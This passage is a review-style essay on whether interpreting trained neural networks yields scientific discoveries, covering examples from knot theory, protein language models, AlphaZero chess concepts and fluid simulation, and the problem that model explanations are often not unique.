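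Researchers can easily find structure inside a model and stop before testing whether the model uses it. Many language models use attention, a mechanism that sets how much each position in a sequence draws on every other. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that in protein models up to 63% of the strongest attention links connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. According to the review, this does not prove that the models rely on the fold to make their predictions.

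If a hypothesis passes an independent test, scientists don't also need to show that the model uses the structure that suggested it. Whether the two amino acids touch doesn't depend on how GenSLM makes its predictions. But laboratory tests are slow and a large model contains thousands of structures, so it makes sense to start with the ones that affect its predictions.

*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) proposes a similar procedure that uses attribution. If a network diagnoses heart conditions from ECG traces better than doctors do, an attribution method can mark the parts of each trace that mattered for the diagnosis, which Mengaldo calls the "machine view". Cardiologists then compare the machine view with what they know. If the network relies on a part of the trace that they consider uninformative, they can investigate why it matters. Their account is an "interpretability-guided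 explanation", which could be a discovery or could add nothing to what they knew.

Mengaldo requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to specialists. He also assumes that the network has learned causal relationships. But if a hospital used one brand of ECG machine for its sickest patients, a network could learn to recognise the brand, and an accurate machine view would then lead the cardiologists to study an artefact. Mengaldo acknowledges the danger of spurious correlations and asks scientists to judge whether a machine view is causal. That is hard to tell by looking at it, so the independent test is very important.

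He sets aside how the network combines the data it relies on, because he considers full access to its inner workings impractical today. An older result in mathematics shows how much researchers can achieve without that access.

### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature $\sigma$, a whole number. Others are geometric and describe the shape of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

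They trained a small network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. On knots it had not seen, it was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2. To find out which invariants mattered, they measured how sensitive the network's error $L$ was to each input $x_i$, averaged over a data set $\mathcal{X}$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

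The three numbers that stood out were the longitudinal translation, $\lambda$, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, $\mu$. A new network given only these three did about as well as the first.

The mathematicians on the team then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, $\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$. It can be pictured using a tube around the knot, with a loop drawn around the tube the short way. A straight path along the tube's surface that leaves the loop at a right angle will eventually meet the loop again, after going once along the knot and some number of turns around the tube. That number, which need not be whole, is the slope (up to a sign). A simple linear model given only the slope also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope seems to contain everything the network had learned.

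Davies and colleagues first conjectured that, for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, every knot $K$ of the type they studied satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2,$$

where vol is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large data sets agreed with this. But the team also built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids specifically to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples. They then proved a corrected version,

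$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3},$$

where inj, the injectivity radius, becomes small when that space has a very narrow part.

The mathematicians understood the new theorem well enough to prove it and draw conclusions from it about surfaces in four dimensions. They did not learn how the network's weights turn geometry into a signature, and the network does not appear in the proof.

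It helped that topologists had already defined every input quantity, so attribution only had to pick three from a familiar list. With proteins, the inputs are letters, and attribution can show that a letter matters but not what larger pattern the model has grouped it into.

### Mostly known biology in a protein model

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, looked for these intermediate concepts in ESM-2, a protein language model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids. They used a small version with 8 million weights and six layers. Each layer describes an amino acid with 320 activations, and they trained sparse autoencoders to rewrite this list of activations, $x$, as

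$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}240} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a fixed direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is.

Simon and Zou compared the features in ESM-2 with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. When Simon and Zou repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, they found no features that matched the biological concepts, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

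The scoring is fairly generous. One feature responds to two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long, and it gets full credit for finding the region. This is reasonable if the feature detects something more specific than the label, but it means a match doesn't show that the feature and the label mean the same thing.

To test whether ESM-2 uses its features, Simon and Zou chose a pattern that is easy to measure. Collagen, the protein in tendons and skin, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden position three places later. When they turned up features for periodic glycines only at the visible glycine, the model also gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Features that respond to any glycine affected only the position where they were turned up. This is good evidence that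 the model uses the periodic features, though the test covered only a handful of the thousands of features that Simon and Zou found.

One feature responds to a position in the Nudix box, a short motif shared by a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou guessed that the remaining protein's label was missing, and another database, InterPro, did list a Nudix motif for it. InterPro recognises many motifs from sequence patterns, so this is weaker confirmation than a laboratory experiment would be. Since InterPro already listed the motif, the feature revealed a gap in Swiss-Prot rather than a new fact about biology. Another feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. That could be new, but Simon and Zou say it still needs validation.

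The researchers learned a lot about what ESM-2 represents. Biologists gained a database correction and some candidate binding sites, but no new account of how any protein works. A later version of *InterPLM* reports that an ESM-2 with 650 million weights contains substantially more interpretable concepts. Finding more concepts that match existing labels would mainly confirm that models learn what biologists already know.

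Other researchers have compared protein features with laboratory measurements. In deep mutational scanning, biologists make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used such measurements only as a check, not for training. Variants in which a mutation silenced a feature at more positions had lost more function in the laboratory. This links the features to measurements of real proteins as well as to databases, although the features again correspond to known annotations.

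*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to discovering new biology. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and the model's features associated with heat-resistant ones included known stabilisers, such as disulfide bonds, and amino acids that nobody had characterised as stabilising. A next step would be to replace these amino acids and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature. Experts had to interpret each feature by hand, which limits how many such hypotheses a team can produce.

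### Chess ideas without names

People have studied chess for centuries, so a new idea about it would be impressive. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that one can nevertheless read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people do not have.

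AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it considered worse, and looked for the simplest direction $v$ in its activations that fits this preference:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

$z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse continuation. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, pushes most entries to zero. If a concept explains a plan because the plan avoids it, the inequality is reversed.

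Many directions found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to a single position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues collected other positions that satisfy the same inequalities. They then looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in these positions and trained it on some of them. They kept a concept only if they found such a version and it learned to solve the remaining positions, which eliminated about 98% of the candidates. The earlier versions learned much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers then removed another 27% of the concepts because they could reconstruct them from human games about as well as from AlphaZero's.

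Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied the remaining concepts without being told what the concepts were. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
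| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and note that the exercise may have just prompted the players to look for stranger moves. This is hard to rule out because the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure how well the players learned to anticipate AlphaZero, which is probably close to playing better, but not identical.

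One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This apparently wasteful detour works because the pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which lets White give up the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage, a sacrifice that loses without the detour.

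If understanding is an ability, the grandmasters seem to have gained some. But neither they nor the researchers can say exactly what the concept is. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear what this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept, and that their descriptions may leave something out. Like Lipton's orrery user, the players may understand something they can't put into words. How new the idea is depends on how it is described. Provoking a weakness is an old strategy, but the way AlphaZero combined it with the sacrifice surprised a world champion.

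### Features that don't fit the physics

In fluid dynamics, researchers already know the equations, so they can compare a network's features with the quantities physicists use. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald did this in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics* for Walrus, a model from the research group Polymathic that predicts how fluids and other continuous materials move. They applied a sparse autoencoder to one layer and got more than 20,000 features. They used enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling, to choose which features to examine. They then compared the features Walrus used in several simulations of shear flow, where neighbouring layers of a fluid slide past each other at different speeds.

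Some groups of features played similar roles across simulations, but only intermittently, and they did not cleanly match any standard way of breaking down a flow. Walrus also made systematic errors, such as spreading energy too widely or concentrating it too much. The researchers linked some of these errors to changes in which features were active.

So they learned something about where Walrus goes wrong, but nothing new about fluids. The mismatch may mean that Walrus predicts flows by shortcuts with no physical meaning, that it uses a valid description physicists have not thought of, or that the autoencoder split a familiar description in an unhelpful way. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald leave open how to tell whether unfamiliar features are informative or "merely effective".

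### Does opacity limit understanding?

Philosophers call a model opaque when its users can't tell how it gets from inputs to outputs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a common worry that opaque models may limit how well scientists can understand the physical system they are studying, because it is hard to extract explanations and answers to what-if questions from these models.

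Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model's opacity is usually not what stops scientists from learning about the world from it. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Coins of two kinds sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every coin would accept a mixed neighbourhood.

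The model shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences. It does not show that real cities became segregated this way, because racist institutions might be the entire cause. Sullivan calls this gap link uncertainty, which she defines as a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between a model and its target phenomenon. Years later, researchers reduced it somewhat by finding limited evidence that such preferences influence where people move, though the model had not become any more transparent. People can also learn the same thing from the model whether they run it with coins or with software they have never read. Sullivan concludes that an opaque network can likewise help people understand a phenomenon if there is good evidence linking the two.

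One could object that Schelling's model was never opaque in the relevant way, because everyone knew its central rule and so sociologists knew what to look for in real cities. If nobody can say what a network relies on, it is unclear what evidence would link it to the world. Sullivan seems to allow for this in later work, where she says that the high-level features a model relies on matter, not the inner details of how it works. That is plausible, but it implies that scientists need some transparency. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, also accepts that they need more of it when a mistake would do more harm.

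Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison between networks and toy models like Schelling's, and discusses networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity but not its cause, as Kepler's laws do. If networks are models of this kind, even excellent evidence that a network fits the data would leave the cause unexplained.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) defends opaque models on different grounds. It relies on the old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that an idea is right. If a network's output is itself the finding, as when AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, its opacity matters because nobody can inspect the reasons for the output. If the network only suggests where to look, and scientists justify the resulting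 claim by other means, its opacity doesn't affect whether the claim is justified.

The knot theorem is Duede's first case, and it fits his argument well. The network's 78% accuracy gave the mathematicians a reason to keep looking, but it plays no part in the proof. The case fits Sullivan's account less neatly. She holds that Schelling's model still helps explain once its link to real cities is secure, whereas mathematicians could delete the knot network and lose only the record of how the theorem was found.

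The protein study supports Sullivan on one point. Researchers can interpret the feature for bacterial binding sites well enough to say what it seems to detect. They are still unsure about the enzymes themselves, and studying ESM-2 further won't settle that.

Chess is a harder case for her view, because opacity does limit understanding there. AlphaZero plays so well that its connection to the game is hardly in doubt, yet no one can state the concept that the grandmasters studied. Still, the players' better scores suggest that opacity does not prevent understanding entirely.

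Opacity also causes a problem that Duede's argument does not cover. It kept Rosenfeld and Sonnewald from getting a hypothesis about fluids to test, though it did not make anyone believe something false about fluids. Even the knot network was useful only because attribution made it slightly less opaque. Duede also asks whether a claim is justified, which is different from whether anyone understands it. The Riemann proof, which he later criticised with De Toffoli, is justified without anyone having examined Claude's internals. The topologists also understood their theorem, because they had found the proof themselves.

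### Building mechanisms in from the start

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, doubt that examining trained models is a good route to discovery. They argue that interpretability is about the model, not the world, and that a model trained only to predict may contain no mechanism worth finding. They cite the orbit network that failed to apply Newton's law, and two models trained on gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT, whose attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Models of this kind also did no better than simple methods at predicting what happens when biologists disturb a gene.

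Learning about a model is different from learning about the world, but this is a problem only for researchers who don't test their findings independently. The knot theorem, for example, is a result about knots, not just about the model. Finding that Geneformer had learned which genes are active together was also useful, because it gives biologists a reason not to treat the model's internal links as a map of gene control. The stronger objection is that no method can extract a mechanism that a model never learned. It is still unclear how often models fail to learn the mechanism, since linear probes did recover some information about forces from the orbit network.

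Posner and colleagues propose "mechanistic world models", whose parts are mechanisms from the start. They define a mechanism as a pair

$$m = (\mathcal{V}, f),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ contains the things involved, with their properties, and $f$ describes how they change. In a solar system, $\mathcal{V}$ could be two bodies with their masses, positions and velocities, and $f$ could be their mutual attraction. The model would reuse this one mechanism for every pair of bodies instead of learning each orbit separately. To predict, it would run its mechanisms forward. To explain something new, it would combine or refine mechanisms it already has, and add one only when necessary. This resembles Kitcher's account of unification.

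They offer a blueprint, but following it would have drawbacks. Scientists could not apply it to models they already have, such as ESM-2, because it changes what a model learns during training. Scientists might also lose accuracy. Mengaldo notes that models with interpretability built in can do worse on complex tasks, though researchers disagree about how general this is. The Newtonian orbit network, for instance, made worse long-range forecasts than the Keplerian one.

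The design also assumes that the world divides into fairly separate, reusable parts. Posner and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that complex systems are often "nearly decomposable" in this sense. This assumption works well for planets but may work less well for a protein, where a change in one place can alter the shape far away. Identifying the parts is also difficult, because scientific data often come as images or sequences, and finding the right variables in them is a large share of the scientific work.

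A mechanism inside such a model would be much easier to interpret than a feature of Walrus. It would still be a hypothesis about the world, because different sets of mechanisms can produce the same observations. Scientists would have to test it by experiment.

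## Why a model may have no single correct explanation

Explanations of a model need checking, just as hypotheses about the world do. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that there is no source of correct explanations for real systems, so an explanation of a trained network can't be scored by comparing it with the right answer.

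Four common attribution methods disagreed about a single prediction, in which a neural network classified a patient as diabetic. According to one method, the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes, while according to two others it counted in favour. One of the methods may have been wrong, or each may have measured something slightly different. It is hard to tell without the right answer to compare them with.

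A model may also have several correct explanations. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value. Similarly, a model's explanation is identifiable if the available evidence fits only one explanation of the kind researchers are looking for.

### Rules that the evidence cannot separate

Suppose a table has two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal, perhaps because two identical thermometers hang side by side. Models that output $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ will agree on every row, as will any model that outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with $w_1+w_2=2$. Adding more rows in which the columns are equal won't distinguish these models.

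Someone who can run the model on new inputs can easily tell the three rules apart, because they give 2, 0 and 1 when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. But in practice the thermometers always give the same reading, and it is debatable whether an explanation should depend on inputs that never occur. Rawal and colleagues think it should not. One of their reasons is that a developer could build a model that discriminates against real people but does not discriminate on the unrealistic inputs that many explanation methods use.

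Inside a network, the problem can survive even if one tests every possible input. Suppose one layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $B$ and the next multiplies the result by $A$, so the output is $ABx$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$AB = (AR)(R^{-1}B).$$

A network with the layers $R^{-1}B$ and $AR$ therefore behaves identically to one with the layers $B$ and $A$, although its intermediate numbers are different. For example, one network might store $x_1$ and $x_2$ and then add them, while another might store the sum $x_1+x_2$ and the difference $x_1-x_2$ and then output the sum.

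Most networks apply a nonlinear step between layers, which rules out most choices of $R$. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions two kinds of change that are still possible. One can reorder the units and, if the nonlinear step is the common ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), double a unit's input and halve its output. These changes are harmless, like renaming variables.

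However, when two matrices are multiplied with nothing in between, the full freedom remains. This happens in the small networks that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) study in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The weights that encode each input and the weights that first process it occur only as a product, so Wu and colleagues merge them and explain the product. This seems right, since the network's behaviour depends only on that product.

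### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They asked which algorithm the network used and where in the network it ran.

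Researchers usually approach this question from one of two directions, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. They first ran the network's subnetworks in isolation and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. A match was perfect if changing those neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

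When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

XOR is an unusually easy test because its four input combinations give a wrong explanation few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This suggests that size alone does not remove the problem, although the part they searched was again tiny.

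### Two mechanisms for one task

Researchers have also published conflicting explanations without intending to. They studied networks that had learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Each network receives two of them, $x$ and $y$, and must output their combination, $x\star y$.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying matrices, $\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(x\star y)$. On their account, the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $z$ by

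$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(x\star y\star z^{-1}),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $z$ is correct. This generalises the circuit for addition modulo 113, where the score was a cosine.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and proposed that it works by elimination, with no matrix multiplication. The proposed mechanism uses cosets, which are sets of permutations such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. Each neuron corresponds to one coset, and its two inputs cancel when the correct answer belongs to that coset. Otherwise the neuron becomes active and makes the answers outside the coset more likely. Together, many such neurons rule out every answer except the correct one.

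Wu and colleagues found that both groups had correctly described individual neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. The network's weights contain small sets of vectors, and multiplying a set by any of the matrices only reorders it. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron has both the representation property and the coset property exactly when it comes from such a set.

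They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A good explanation shows which cases must come out the same, so a program should be able to use it to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. Proofs based on the coset explanation never guaranteed accuracy above 0%. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. For roughly half of the networks they guaranteed nothing, and many of these networks departed from the proposed mechanism.

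Both groups described part of the network accurately and then proposed an algorithm that went beyond what they had established, so their dispute does not show that one network had two correct mechanisms. It does show how hard explanations are to check, because it arose even though the networks had a single hidden layer and mathematicians fully understand the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because a partly correct one may be too vague to support a proof.

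### Features that change from run to run

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired each feature with its best match in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the two pointed in similar enough directions. Only 42% of the features were shared. For larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, 30% were shared.

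The features that appeared in only one run were often meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Simon and Zou might therefore get a different list of protein features if they trained their autoencoders again. That would matter to someone trying to count the concepts in ESM-2 or show that one is absent.

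Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more encouraging results in 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% did so in at most 5%. Removing the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones, which tended to respond to rare word fragments or to punctuation.

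Individual unstable features rarely reappeared from run to run, but together they covered similar directions each time. Similarly, two people can draw axes at different angles on the same sheet of paper, and neither pair is the right one. The matrix $R$ above describes the same kind of freedom. In such cases it makes sense to treat the subspace, which corresponds to the sheet, as the finding and the particular axes as a choice.

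Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. People can usually put a feature such as "country names in legal citations" into words, but a subspace of many dimensions is much harder to describe, so it may be less intelligible even though it is more reproducible.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If you test 1,000 places in a dead brain at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by chance.

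*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study neural networks often make similar mistakes. The paper describes a test that ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with random weights. This network had learned nothing about films or even English, but several components of its activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

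Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but not every false finding of this kind. A network with random weights scrambles the words it receives without erasing them, so a probe can still learn which scrambled patterns go with praise. The probe's accuracy is real, even though the network itself has learned nothing.

The paper collects similar results for other methods. Attribution maps can look plausible even after someone randomises the network's weights. Methods that match a network to an algorithm can find matches in random networks, and sparse autoencoders find features in random networks that seem interpretable. Gerasimov and colleagues found such features when they trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2. The features still scored highly on automatic tests of how well people or models could describe them, but few were stable across runs.

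The direct remedy is to compare the trained network with random copies of it. Let $T$ be the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_1,\dots,T_B$ be the results for $B$ random copies. The test estimates how often a random copy would do at least as well:

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B+1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

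The researchers ran this test on three kinds of probe. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia 160M. Much of this information was already present in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. Random layers slightly weakened it and trained layers slightly strengthened it, so the trained model was clearly ahead by the final layers.

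When a probe succeeds, researchers can mistakenly credit the model's layers with information that was already in the words. Simon and Zou guarded against this mistake with a comparison to a shuffled copy of ESM-2. These results don't show that BERT lacks information about praise or parts of speech.

### Explanations as estimates

Passing a comparison with random networks is a minimal requirement, and the paper's larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A polling company estimates a country's vote from a sample and reports a margin of error. A researcher who identifies a circuit is also making an estimate, from a limited number of inputs and experiments, and another sample might have led to a different circuit.

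To make the comparison exact, one has to specify three things: the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. A question might be "What happens to the output if this neuron is switched off?" If $q$ is such a question, drawn from a chosen range $\mu$, the error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\big],$$

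where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The best explanation has the smallest error. If exactly one allowed explanation achieves it, the task is identifiable. If several tie, a researcher should report all of them rather than whichever one the software happened to return. The paper also asks researchers to report how much their result varies with the data and the random seed, and which rival explanations they have ruled out.

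Someone who believes that each network implements one true algorithm can accept all this, because they too need evidence that singles out that algorithm. A more serious worry is that researchers could choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. The paper acknowledges that the framework cannot prevent this and asks only that researchers disclose their choice.

Reporting every explanation that fits equally well is also impractical for large models. Méloux and colleagues could list the circuits of a network with a handful of neurons, but nobody can do so for a language model. Researchers can instead repeat an analysis many times and report how much the results differ. This shows some of the uncertainty, but it misses any explanation that their method never produces.

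### Planting a known answer

Researchers can address the lack of right answers by building test cases that have them. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding vectors from a list of 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run. Each of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, even though the method recovered the plane much better than chance. Because the researchers knew the true features, they could tell that the autoencoders had got the individual directions wrong, which no experiment on GPT-2 alone could establish.

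Planting a mechanism in a trained network is harder, because choosing a task does not determine how the network will solve it. The XOR network's designers knew what it computed but could not explain how. To address this, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a task with two rules in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. After one cue, the network had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Before searching for circuits, they switched off components directly and confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. Their method then correctly found two different circuits.

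Such tests can show that a method fails, and they give some reason to trust one that passes, but they don't establish that a large language model works like the planted example. A method that separates copying from memory in a small network may still miss mechanisms that nobody has thought to plant.

### Ruling out rivals by intervention

Another reply is that researchers can experiment on a network far more freely than neuroscientists can on a brain, but those experiments can still support several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If researchers switch off either component, the output is still correct because the other is enough. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ therefore all pass the usual test of working on their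 own. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single explanation either, because $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are equally small.

If we now set the input to 0 and force $A$ to be 1, the network outputs 1, but someone who thought that only $B$ mattered would expect 0. Forcing $B$ instead refutes the circuit $\{A\}$ in the same way, so only $\{A,B\}$ remains. As with the two thermometers, the solution is to make two things that normally agree differ. This was easy here because we knew which two components to separate.

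Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that conclusions about a real language model can depend on the choice of intervention. He selected 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with ones recorded on other capital questions barely changed anything. The values were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons could hardly have been distinguishing Paris from Stockholm, even though the first intervention alone might suggest that they help store the capitals.

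That intervention ruled out one plausible explanation, but others left several in place. Yavuz also asked questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with ones from the simpler question about the main character. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one.

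Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. So a group of neurons that can change an answer is not necessarily the group responsible for it.

Stander and colleagues used interventions to support their coset mechanism for the permutation networks. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where that mechanism could not be at work, and the results still appeared to support it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates showing that a component affects the output from showing what it does. Interventions are very good at refuting explanations, but how much we can trust an explanation that survives them depends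 on which alternatives researchers thought to test.

### True at different levels

Several explanations can be true at once. One can explain a calculator by its electronic circuits or by the rules of arithmetic, and the two explanations do not conflict. Makou and colleagues found something similar in language models. In their main task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They built the sequences from tokens of varying frequency and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

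Circuits for common and rare tokens seem to perform the same computation, although their different connections looked like evidence of different mechanisms. Connections found only for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a much less reassuring result for GPT-2 by varying the method instead of the inputs. He searched for the circuit that picks the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to …". All the settings he tried came from published software, and 7,561 combinations of them produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict. About 48% of the circuits located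 the computation mainly in the model's early layers, and 44% mainly in its late layers.

Part of this disagreement may arise because some settings changed how the method switched components off or how it measured success, so two analysts with different settings were not quite explaining the same thing. But when Mahale compared only circuits that shared a measure of success, pairs still led to different statements about the model 59% of the time, down from 73%. The circuits did contain some information, since pairs of equal size disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The study covers one small model and one task, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

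Appealing to levels also does not rebut Méloux and colleagues, who fixed the level in advance and looked for conflicting explanations within it. They mention a different defence, that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They also compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motion with different quantities and make identical predictions.

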